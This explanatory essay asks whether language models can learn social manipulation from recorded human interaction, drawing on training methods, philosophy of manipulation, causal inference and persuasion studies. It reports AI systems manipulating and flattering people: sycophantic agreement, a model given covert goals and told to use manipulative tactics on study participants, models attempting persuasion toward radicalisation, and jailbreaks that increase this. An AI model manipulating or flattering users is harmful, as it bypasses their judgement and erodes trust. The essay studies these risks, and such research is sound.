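# Whether AI systems can learn social manipulation from recorded human interaction

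## What is disputed, and how AI systems are trained

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from predicting existing text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the models behind its Claude chatbot, puts the training text at more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Text on that scale includes sales scripts, courtroom speeches, negotiation transcripts, memoirs of con artists and long public arguments. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence for language models, draws on one source of such arguments, ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it.

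People who think about AI disagree on whether anyone, or anything, can learn social manipulation from records alone. Social manipulation here loosely means using communication to get people to believe or do things, whether by fair or unfair means. A model is trained on many arguments, sales talks and confidence tricks, but during that training it has never tried one on a person and had it fail.

One view is that AI systems can learn social manipulation from recorded interactions alone. To predict what a seller will say next and how the customer will respond, a model has to learn a good deal about what influences customers. It can then use that knowledge when someone asks it to sell.

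Others hold that models can learn from records to predict people but not to influence them. Knowing what usually follows a compliment is different from knowing what a particular person would do if you complimented them. People learn the second by trying and getting it wrong, and models get hardly any such practice on people.

Another answer is that human social skill rests on faculties that natural selection built over a very long time. On this view, a machine developed in another way lacks those faculties and will be weaker with people than its other abilities suggest.

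The practice view and the evolutionary view both predict that a model trained only on recorded interaction will be clumsy with people, but they imply different remedies. If the model lacks practice, a developer with enough money and volunteers can supply it, but more practice may not help much if the model lacks an evolved faculty.

In an online discussion of how humans might fare against a smarter AI, one participant expected people to keep a relative advantage in understanding people, partly because they learn from experience and have inherited dispositions that help them interpret it. Another objected that most of their own learning came from reading, and that an AI trained on textbooks, scientific papers, Wikipedia and personal stories from Reddit would know a lot about manipulating humans if its algorithm were good enough. Someone replied by listing things in the room that they had not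 learned about by reading, which were a door, a flask, lamps, honey and the fridge. They added that even with subjects they had read about, they had usually learned more by applying what they read, because words leave out some of the details.

The list of objects is the weaker half of that reply. People learn what honey is by encountering it, but that has little bearing on persuasion, which people do mostly in words. The point about missing details is harder to dismiss. A negotiation manual may advise silence after naming a price without conveying how long to stay silent or with whom. But models also train on transcripts of people negotiating, more than any person could read, and these may contain some of what the manual omits.

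The objector reports learning mostly from reading, but brings to each book decades of dealing with other people, so their success doesn't show what reading would do for a learner without that background. This doesn't mean that experience is everything. In a separate discussion of how to teach social skills, one commenter granted that nobody acquires them by reading alone in an empty room, but complained that people who insist on experience tend to overlook what words can convey.

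### The stages of training

Training a model involves more than having it read text, and how much more depends on the stage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a fairly standard sequence. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, have random values. Pretraining on large bodies of text turns this network into a "base model". Post-training, which covers everything afterwards, adapts the base model to some use, such as following instructions.

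In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For example, a transcript might show a customer saying that a used car costs too much and the seller offering a test drive. The model scores well if it gave that offer a high probability. The score doesn't depend on whether the customer then bought the car, and any sale that appears later in the transcript is just more text to predict. The model's prediction also can't change what the customer says next, because the conversation has already been recorded.

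Some developers divide pretraining further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model of that name, lists pretraining proper, then "midtraining", then an extension to longer documents. A base model may therefore have been trained on a second, more selective set of data after the general one.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. This is imitation of chosen examples, and the arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining. The reinforcement learning that usually follows is different in kind. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of what post-training does for reasoning, sets out the two objectives side by side:

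$$\text{Fine-tuning: maximise } \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning: maximise } \sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, *D* the dataset, π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt, and *R* a score. In fine-tuning, the dataset contains both prompts and responses. In reinforcement learning, it contains only prompts, and the model produces the responses and is trained to maximise their average score.

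Suppose a model responding to the customer who finds the car too expensive has a 70% chance of defending the price and a 30% chance of offering a test drive. If the example in the dataset defends the price, fine-tuning makes that response more likely, whether or not it helps sales. Now suppose a scoring rule gives 1 to the test drive and 0 to the defence. The model's average score is 0.3, and reinforcement learning can raise it only by making the test drive more common. The model now learns from scores on its own responses, so what it learns about depends on where those scores come from. In this example they come from a rule and not from a customer's reaction, so the training still doesn't show the model how customers respond.

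For mathematics or programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. For conversation, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the steps. Human annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers use those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

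*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as "the environment" for this training, meaning that it responds to the model's actions in place of people. An annotator comparing two replies to the car buyer judges them as a reader with no money at stake, and the reward model is a step further removed from a real buyer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, which limits how far the scores can move it from habits it formed earlier.

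*ToMAP* (2025) trained small language models to persuade by having them argue with another language model, which played the customer's part directly. The score was how far the second model's stated agreement shifted between the start and the end of the conversation. For comparison, the study fine-tuned one version on conversations in which the untrained persuader had happened to succeed. Neither version practised on a human being. The comparison version imitates a record, but the record is of a model's own successful attempts, which puts it somewhere between watching and practising.

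*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by where the training examples come from. Learning is "on-policy" if the responses come from the current model and "off-policy" if they come from another source. This is close to the difference between acting and watching. However, it doesn't take into account who received the responses, and a model can do a great deal of on-policy learning without affecting anyone.

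People influence training in two ways, as annotators and as users. Annotators compare the model's replies and may prefer one that flatters them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers of commercial systems keep updating the preference data and reward models, so that over successive rounds the model's output shapes human reactions, which in turn shape the model. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A conversation in that data could contain a real attempt to persuade someone and that person's response. If an earlier model made the attempt, however, the later model is trained on a transcript of it, and whether that counts as practice depends on whether one treats the two models as the same learner.

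The standard pipeline does not include the kind of learning the practice view describes, in which a model tries to change a person's belief or decision, finds out whether it succeeded, and learns from the result.

### Base models and finished chatbots

The chatbots that most people use have been through every stage of training, which makes them difficult to use as evidence in this dispute. If one of them is very good at persuading people, that counts against the evolutionary view, because the chatbot lacks the evolved faculties that the view says are required. It counts much less against the practice view, whose defenders can argue that the chatbot got a kind of practice from the annotators, reward models and user conversations.

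A chatbot's poor performance is also hard to interpret. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that post-training typically includes adherence to safety policies. A model that declines to manipulate someone may be following that training rather than reaching the limit of its ability.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) also warns that if developers fine-tuned a model on questions about social situations, a good score on such questions may reflect that training and be weak evidence of general ability. But the paper also cites evidence that the scores of base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlate once researchers account for the tasks used in tuning, and it takes this as a sign that tuning does little to change underlying ability. The correlation gives the records view limited support, because if tuning improved every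 model by a similar amount, the better base models would still score higher afterwards and the correlation would be just as strong.

Base models are the cleaner test because they have been trained only on recorded text. If one could persuade people well, that would be strong evidence against the view that the skill requires practice. But base models are hard to test because they continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions. A base model may respond to a question with three more in the same style, so it can fail a test without attempting the task, even if it has the skill being tested.

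One way round this is to look directly at the probabilities a model assigns. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used this method with the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In the task, a character puts an object in one place and a second character moves it. The researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence about where the first character thinks the object is, or where they go to get it, and counted the location to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Base and post-trained models could take the same test because it required no instructions.

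Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a false-belief test on 17 models and followed one family, OLMo 2, through its training. They could do this because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released the full training data and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They could also confirm that the test stories were absent from the data. OLMo 2 rose above chance on false beliefs after about an eighth of its pretraining, long before any fine-tuning. Across the 17 models, post-training raised the odds of a correct answer by about 40% for instruction-tuned versions and roughly doubled them for versions trained to reason. The gains were uneven, and reasoning training made models worse on some versions of the task. At least some of this ability therefore comes from learning from recorded text, though predicting where a fictional character will look is very different from influencing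 a real person.

Sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to go along with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, is closer to manipulation and gives a similar picture. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. It examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The heads that carry a stated opinion were already active in the base model. In the tuned version, the ten strongest of these had more than twice the effect, averaging 0.116 against 0.051 on the study's scale, while the heads that retrieve the answer itself hardly changed. Post-training therefore amplified a mechanism that had formed in pretraining. However, a readiness to agree is not the same as skill at flattery, and larger models may develop differently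 from the single small one studied.

Even base models are becoming weaker evidence of what a model can learn from recorded human interaction alone. Anthropic lists synthetic text generated by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If those other models had been through post-training, a newer model pretrained on their text indirectly picks up some of the effects of the feedback used in that post-training.

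### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about AI and manipulation mistakenly uses evidence about one question to answer another. Whether the skill can in principle be learned from records depends on what the records contain and what any learner could extract from them. Even if all of today's base models failed at persuasion, that wouldn't settle the question, since a larger model or a better algorithm might succeed on the same data.

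Whether present systems *have* the skill must be determined by measurement, ideally on people, regardless of how the systems acquired it. Someone worried about being manipulated by a chatbot next week needs only this question answered, not the other two.

The hardest question to answer is which stage of training produced the skill. This requires comparing the same model at different stages of training, and the companies with the strongest chatbots generally don't release their base models. The detailed evidence therefore comes mostly from smaller open models like OLMo 2, and outsiders are least able to study how the most persuasive systems were trained.

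## What counts as a social manipulation skill

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is, though they mostly agree on examples of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with a hypothetical man, Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons and doesn't want to use force. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, at least in some circumstances.

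Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, fairly or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion. A rational persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs.

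Manipulation doesn't require lies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but removes the acceptable alternatives, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

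One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but it is hard to read this in a way that covers the right cases. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine, because viewers would act on a message without thinking about it. On this strict reading, none of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya still thinks about what to do while he nags or charms her. A looser reading, on which any non-rational influence is manipulation, is too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview, because clothes make an impression but are poor evidence of how someone works. It would be odd to call this manipulation.

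Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection well, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, since the parent knows what is going on. AI researchers often use covertness as a criterion anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends it as a proxy measure but concedes that guilt trips are an exception, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often, not always, covert.

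Others see manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind, as Shakespeare's Iago does to Othello. This view has difficulty explaining why emotional blackmail seems manipulative. If Irving truthfully warns Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, he hasn't tricked her.

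Emotional blackmail fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. On this view, the manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, but not one so severe that no reasonable person would refuse. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

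Joel Rudinow combined the approaches in 1978 by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers most examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. More recently, Shlomo Cohen has argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clear cases.

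A test of AI systems can use a list of tactics instead of a definition of manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), for example, sorts 15 strategies into those that distort information, those that exploit emotions and those that hide a longer plan. But tactics require very different skills. Nagging takes little more than persistence, while Iago's deception of Othello requires knowing what Othello already believes and what he would infer from a handkerchief. A system could therefore be good at some kinds of manipulation with hardly any social understanding.

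### Manipulation without intentions

On some accounts, a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray, a requirement that is hard to apply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out layouts, notifications and content on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes for a candidate. The algorithm could end up using the same tactics as a human manipulator without having anything like a human's intention.

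One view is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that it does, so an algorithm, which has none, isn't manipulating anyone. A compromise is to reserve the full sense of the word for people and say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or have "manipulation-like" effects. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it.

Requiring a conscious intention would exclude some plausible cases of manipulation even among people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. But dropping intention altogether would count too much as manipulation. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, someone sets off in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement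 of an old relationship. That person has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) counts influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. An aim can be a function, so the definition covers a "watch next video" button that is there to keep people watching, but it excludes purely accidental influence. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would be manipulative by definition. The risk seems real for a model trained to predict text, because its training rewards likely words whether or not they give anyone a reason.

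Carroll and colleagues divide the problem into four aspects that researchers might measure separately: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

- A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so improves its score in training.
- It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't require consciousness. A possible test is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.
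- *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- One way to define *harm* is to ask whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

None of these criteria is enough alone. A program that chooses exercises for mathematics students has an incentive to change their beliefs, and would be useless without that incentive. Harm is hard to measure because people change even without the system's influence, and deciding which changes are bad involves contested values.

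The incentive test also gives an odd result for learning from records. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to influence anyone, yet Carroll and colleagues say the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models is by imitating manipulative passages, such as those in novels. They conclude that one has to examine the training data as well as the objective.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation and deception without mentioning intent. It reserves the term "strategic deception" for deceptive behaviour that depends on particular rewards or instructions. An experimenter can test for this dependence by changing the rewards or instructions.

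The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. Where intent does matter, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could infer it from the aims of the designers or users, or rely on foreseeable effects, as in negligence.

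If a chatbot talks someone out of their savings, the money is lost whether or not the chatbot had a conscious aim. Planning is the part of intent that is useful for judging skill, because a system that tracks its progress toward a goal can change its approach when it isn't getting closer.

### Knowledge, ability, tendency and success

People often confuse four things when they make claims about manipulative AI. *Knowledge* is being able to describe manipulation tactics and explain why they work. *Ability* is being able to use them well when trying to. *Tendency* is how often a system uses them without anyone asking it to. *Success* is whether real people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result, which also depends on the people, the subject and how much they trust the system.

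A dataset can supply knowledge of manipulation, skill at it, or an inclination toward it without supplying the others. A police course on fraud would teach a model how tricks work without including any of a fraudster's patter, whereas recordings of fraudsters' calls would supply only the patter. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals could make a model less inclined to manipulate people while leaving its knowledge in place, and other fine-tuning could make it attempt manipulation more often without improving its skill.

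Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make a similar argument in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, but they don't test it with an experiment. They think models absorb the human record of bargaining and coercion along with everything else, but don't always display the strategies they can represent. In their view, training on human feedback makes cooperative patterns more prominent but doesn't remove the coercive ones.

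Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured only tendency. They had models talk to simulated people and counted how often the models tried to persuade them, whether or not the attempts succeeded. Many models were willing to try even on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) could make them more willing. This count is a poor measure of how dangerous such attempts would be, because it treats a clumsy attempt the same as a skilled one.

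Akbulut and colleagues measured a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its success at it, in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, or read a set of one-sided cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to support the policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive.

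In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. On other topics, the version told to manipulate sometimes had more influence, strengthening more participants' existing beliefs about investments and reversing more participants' preferences about supplements.

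Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in participants' beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations don't establish cause, because a model might appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting.

There are two further reasons for caution. Another language model identified the tactics from the text alone, which can be ambiguous. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of a benign conversation. The researchers also counted every change of belief, whether manipulation or a good argument caused it. They therefore call their measure *persuasive* efficacy, and it can't show how much of the model's success came from manipulation.

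### The parts of the skill

The ability to manipulate someone has several parts, and a model may have some and lack others. They are easiest to see in an example, such as a customer telling a seller that a used car costs too much.

| Part | In the car sale | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the person's state | Working out whether the customer can't afford the car, distrusts it or is bargaining | Compare the model's guess with what the customer says in private |
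| Predicting the response | Judging how this customer would react to a discount or a test drive | Compare the prediction with the actual reaction |
| Choosing an approach | Picking the offer most likely to lead to a sale | Let the model choose between ready-made offers and compare its sales with those from random choices |
| Carrying it out | Making the offer in suitable words at a suitable moment | Give the model and a human seller the same plan and compare results |
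| Adjusting when it fails | Noticing that the test drive hasn't helped and trying something else | Have the customer reject the first approach and see whether the next works better |
| Keeping it up over weeks | Staying consistent and keeping the customer's trust through many calls | Follow the same customers over many conversations |

Most experiments cover only some of these. Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations of at least five exchanges, which lets a model adjust its approach but doesn't show whether it could keep someone's trust for a month. Longer contact also makes other kinds of influence possible. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system can't get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system optimising over many steps could try to.

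### Hard cases

If a fraudster sends the same letter to a million people and tricks one in a thousand into paying, that is successful manipulation on a large scale. But the letter isn't adapted to any reader and can't respond to anyone's doubts. A model that reproduced such a letter from its training data would show that it can retrieve an effective text, which takes almost none of the skills in the table.

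To find out whether a model does more than this, researchers can compare it with a fixed message, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their cards. On policy and investments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. On supplements, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that participants already held. Even when a model outperforms the cards, this doesn't prove that it judged participants accurately, because a conversation may simply hold their attention and give them more information.

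A recommender system can succeed in shifting people's tastes without knowledge of why its choices work. It may learn that people who have watched six videos in a series tend to watch the seventh, and exploit their reluctance to waste the time already spent without being able to describe it. Under Klenk's definition, this is manipulation if the system selects videos to hold attention rather than to give people reasons. Under the hidden-influence account, it depends on how well users understand what the system is doing. Either way, if the system learns by trying things on its users, its success is evidence of what a model can learn through practice rather than from records of human interaction.

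A chatbot might also win arguments by citing many facts. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which factual richness did more than personalisation to make chatbots persuasive. If the facts are true, relevant and fairly chosen, and people have time to weigh them, this is rational persuasion. If the chatbot selects facts to mislead, as with the list of plane crashes, or produces them faster than people can check them, it is closer to manipulation. The chatbot doesn't need to know much about the person in either case. A high score in a persuasion experiment may therefore reflect wide knowledge and fluent writing more than social skill.

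A model might be able to describe a confidence trick perfectly but be unable to carry one out. It could explain how the trickster gains the victim's trust and lets them win a little at first, but miss the moment when a real victim becomes suspicious. Small children, by contrast, can sometimes manipulate their parents long before they can explain how. The model would score higher than the child on a question-and-answer test, but the child might score higher on a test of what each can get out of an adult.

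## What can be learned about influence by watching

A model trained on recordings learns what usually follows what. To influence people, it would need to know what would follow if it acted, which can be different even when the records are perfect. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) mentions a region where sales of ice cream and sunglasses rise and fall together. A shopkeeper who sees sunglasses selling fast can safely order more ice cream, but giving away sunglasses in winter wouldn't increase ice cream sales.

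Statisticians write P(outcome | action) for how often an outcome occurs in the cases where someone took the action. P(outcome | do(action)) is how often it would occur under an intervention, meaning that one takes the action in every case, regardless of what normally prompts people to take it. The two probabilities are equal if a coin toss decides when people act. They can differ greatly if some other factor, called a confounder, affects both the choice of action and the outcome.

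### Stories and facts

Suppose there are records of 1,000 attempts at persuasion, half with sympathetic listeners and half with hostile ones. The persuaders can usually tell which kind they are facing. They mostly tell stories to sympathetic listeners and give facts to hostile ones.

| Listener | Approach | Conversations | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Story | 400 | 60% | 240 |
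| Sympathetic | Facts | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Hostile | Story | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Hostile | Facts | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Stories succeeded in 250 of 500 conversations (50%) and facts in 150 of 500 (30%). Yet facts did better by ten percentage points both with listeners who were easy to persuade and with those who were hard to persuade. Stories had the higher overall rate only because persuaders told 80% of them to people who were easy to persuade.

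To work out what would happen if persuaders used one approach on everyone, one has to weight each success rate by how common that kind of listener is overall:

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{story})) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{facts})) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

The misleading totals weight the same success rates differently. Of the people who heard a story, 80% were sympathetic and 20% were hostile, so the total for stories is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

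A model that predicts a 50% chance of success after a story has learned the records correctly, and 50% is the right forecast when one of these persuaders begins another story. But the forecast can mislead someone who uses it to choose what to say. A system that told everyone stories would succeed 35% of the time, when it could have succeeded 45% of the time.

Correcting for the listener's attitude is easy if the records include it, because one can then compare stories and facts among listeners with the same attitude. A hostile opening remark would be enough to indicate attitude, but any such sign must come before the persuader chooses between a story and facts. A warm reply after a story may be an effect of the story, so comparing only people who replied warmly would hide part of that effect.

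More records won't help if they contain no trace of the attitude. In another possible world, all listeners are alike, persuaders choose their approach at random, and stories work on 50% of people and facts on 30%. With the attitude missing, both worlds produce identical records, with 250 successes in 500 for stories and 150 in 500 for facts. Yet the best approach is facts in the first world and stories in the second, and no algorithm could tell from these records which world it was in. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is the usual situation. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem, observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions in almost all causal models. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) concludes from this that training a model to predict observations need not make it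 competent at answering questions about interventions, at least in the worst cases.

A model that learns from recorded conversations makes worse errors when the record leaves out more of what the persuader noticed. Records of real conversations rarely leave out all of it, since hostile people, for example, tend to sound hostile.

### Whether recordings hold only correlations

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this way of reasoning about causes, argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn nothing beyond associations. People who think models can learn influence from records could reply that the records show people acting on each other, since every sales pitch, for example, is an attempt to change someone's behaviour.

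Every story in the table was a deliberate attempt to persuade someone, yet the totals still lead to the wrong conclusion. An observer also needs to know why the persuader chose that approach. If a call centre switches all its staff to a new script one Monday, the customers' moods didn't affect the choice, so comparing the weeks before and after is fairly informative. A charity that sends out two versions of a letter at random and publishes the results provides even better evidence. A salesperson's memoir can also help. If it says that they tell stories only to customers who are already smiling, it supplies information missing from the data, the customer's mood before the story.

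Text contains many reports of interventions and their results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Passive learning is therefore different from learning from purely observational data, which is the case the theorems apply to.

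Pearl seems to accept part of this. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), he distinguished training a system on data from actual firing squads, one of his standard examples, from training it on texts about causal relationships. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he granted that language models can pick up the causal models people have put into their writing, though he called the result a "salad of rumors".

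Much of the written advice on persuasion comes from people who looked at the totals. The persuaders in the example could honestly write a manual recommending stories, and a model trained on it would acquire a false causal belief. The training data also includes controlled studies of persuasion, but nothing guarantees that a model gives them more weight than such advice.

More recordings of the same kind may not help much. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trained models on recordings of several simulated agents interacting. The amount of data made little difference to how well the models recovered which variables affected which, but they did better when the recordings contained stronger interventions.

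### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner could overcome confounding in recordings by learning a method of investigation from them. Their formal argument assumes a system with a fixed number of variables, some of which affect others, and an expert who can set any of them. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches the rest to find out what affects what, then uses that knowledge to reach a goal. A learner with recordings of the expert doing this on many systems can easily copy the first phase, because the routine is always the same. When it carries out the routine on an unfamiliar system, it gets the same information the expert would have got. It still has to turn that information into a good decision, but this is ordinary generalisation from examples, and confounding in the recordings no longer limits what it can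 learn.

The argument assumes that the learner can intervene while it is being used. The recordings teach the learner how to find things out, but it learns about the new system only by acting on that system.

They tested the idea on a neural network trained by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked in a new random pattern. The network had five steps in which to set variables and see the effects. A cue then indicated which variable to make as large as possible. In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, so the network had to discover from its own experiments a link that no recording contained. It earned nearly the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action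 had given the highest value or changing the variable most correlated with the target.

Two follow-up experiments tested what this success depended on. The network did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experimenting phase, in both training and testing, with one in which it only watched the variables vary by themselves. Variety in the recordings also mattered. The original training set covered 1,277 patterns of links. With 428, the network handled the new link less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

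Setting every variable in turn is impractical when there are many, so another version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked the relevant five, and the recorded expert experimented only on those. The network learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even on combinations it had never seen. This is a more selective kind of experimenting, but it relied on the cue to identify the relevant variables, and a persuader has no such cue to which facts about a stranger matter.

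The researchers then used a game in which the network saw coloured shapes as raw images. In each episode, one hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the network could earn it by picking the object that was unique in that feature. It could first alter objects to test which feature mattered. Networks learned the task much better when they were also trained to predict written explanations of what had happened, such as a statement that the hidden feature was shape.

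Explanations helped even when the recordings were useless on their own. In one set, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations that mentioned one feature, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature. The memoir in which a salesperson says why they told a story provides a similar kind of explanation. A wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the networks just as strongly.

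The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. Lampinen and colleagues described the game in words and put four worked episodes in the prompt. In those episodes, the feature that counted was always one of two. They then tested the model on episodes where a third feature counted. Chinchilla succeeded only when the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both.

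This is direct evidence that pretraining alone can give a model some ability to learn from interventions, but the researchers made the task fairly easy. They tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the best. The worked episodes always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, so the model could copy the sequence of experiments and only had to interpret the results. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did far worse on texture, which came last.

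A model could learn similar routines for dealing with people. Recorded sellers ask a few open questions, mention a price early to see the reaction, and only then decide how to proceed. But the objects in the game stayed the same however often the model tested them, and every test gave a clear result. With people, the model would get only a few trials each, and each trial would change the person. A customer who has just turned down a clumsy offer is warier than before, and an answer like "maybe" is hard to interpret.

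### Current models as experimenters

Chinchilla is now several generations old. Tests from 2026 put much stronger models in comparable situations, but post-training may account for some of the models' ability, and none of the tests involves influencing people.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models look for the direct causes of an outcome in simulated systems, using a limited number of observations and experiments. They gave the variables meaningless names so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training. *CausaLab* (2026), a similar test, draws a new hidden system in each episode for the same reason.

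Liu and colleagues found that the models were much better at interpreting experiments than at designing them. Their typical mistakes were failing to test a variable, or changing it without holding the others fixed. In systems with linear effects, these design failures accounted for 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could attribute to a cause. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of properly controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With results from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9. GPT-6 Astra, designing its own experiments, got all 15 right.

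Liu and colleagues also gave three models that never ran controlled experiments a written five-step procedure for running them. The models then ran several per system and identified the causes exactly in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that one can install the behaviour but not the capability. That seems too strong, since two of the models that run controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%. Some models appear to have mainly lacked a page of instructions, which text can supply.

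*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models misleading data, confounded or filtered, about a failing production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre. Each model had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair, with about 25 controls to choose from. GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

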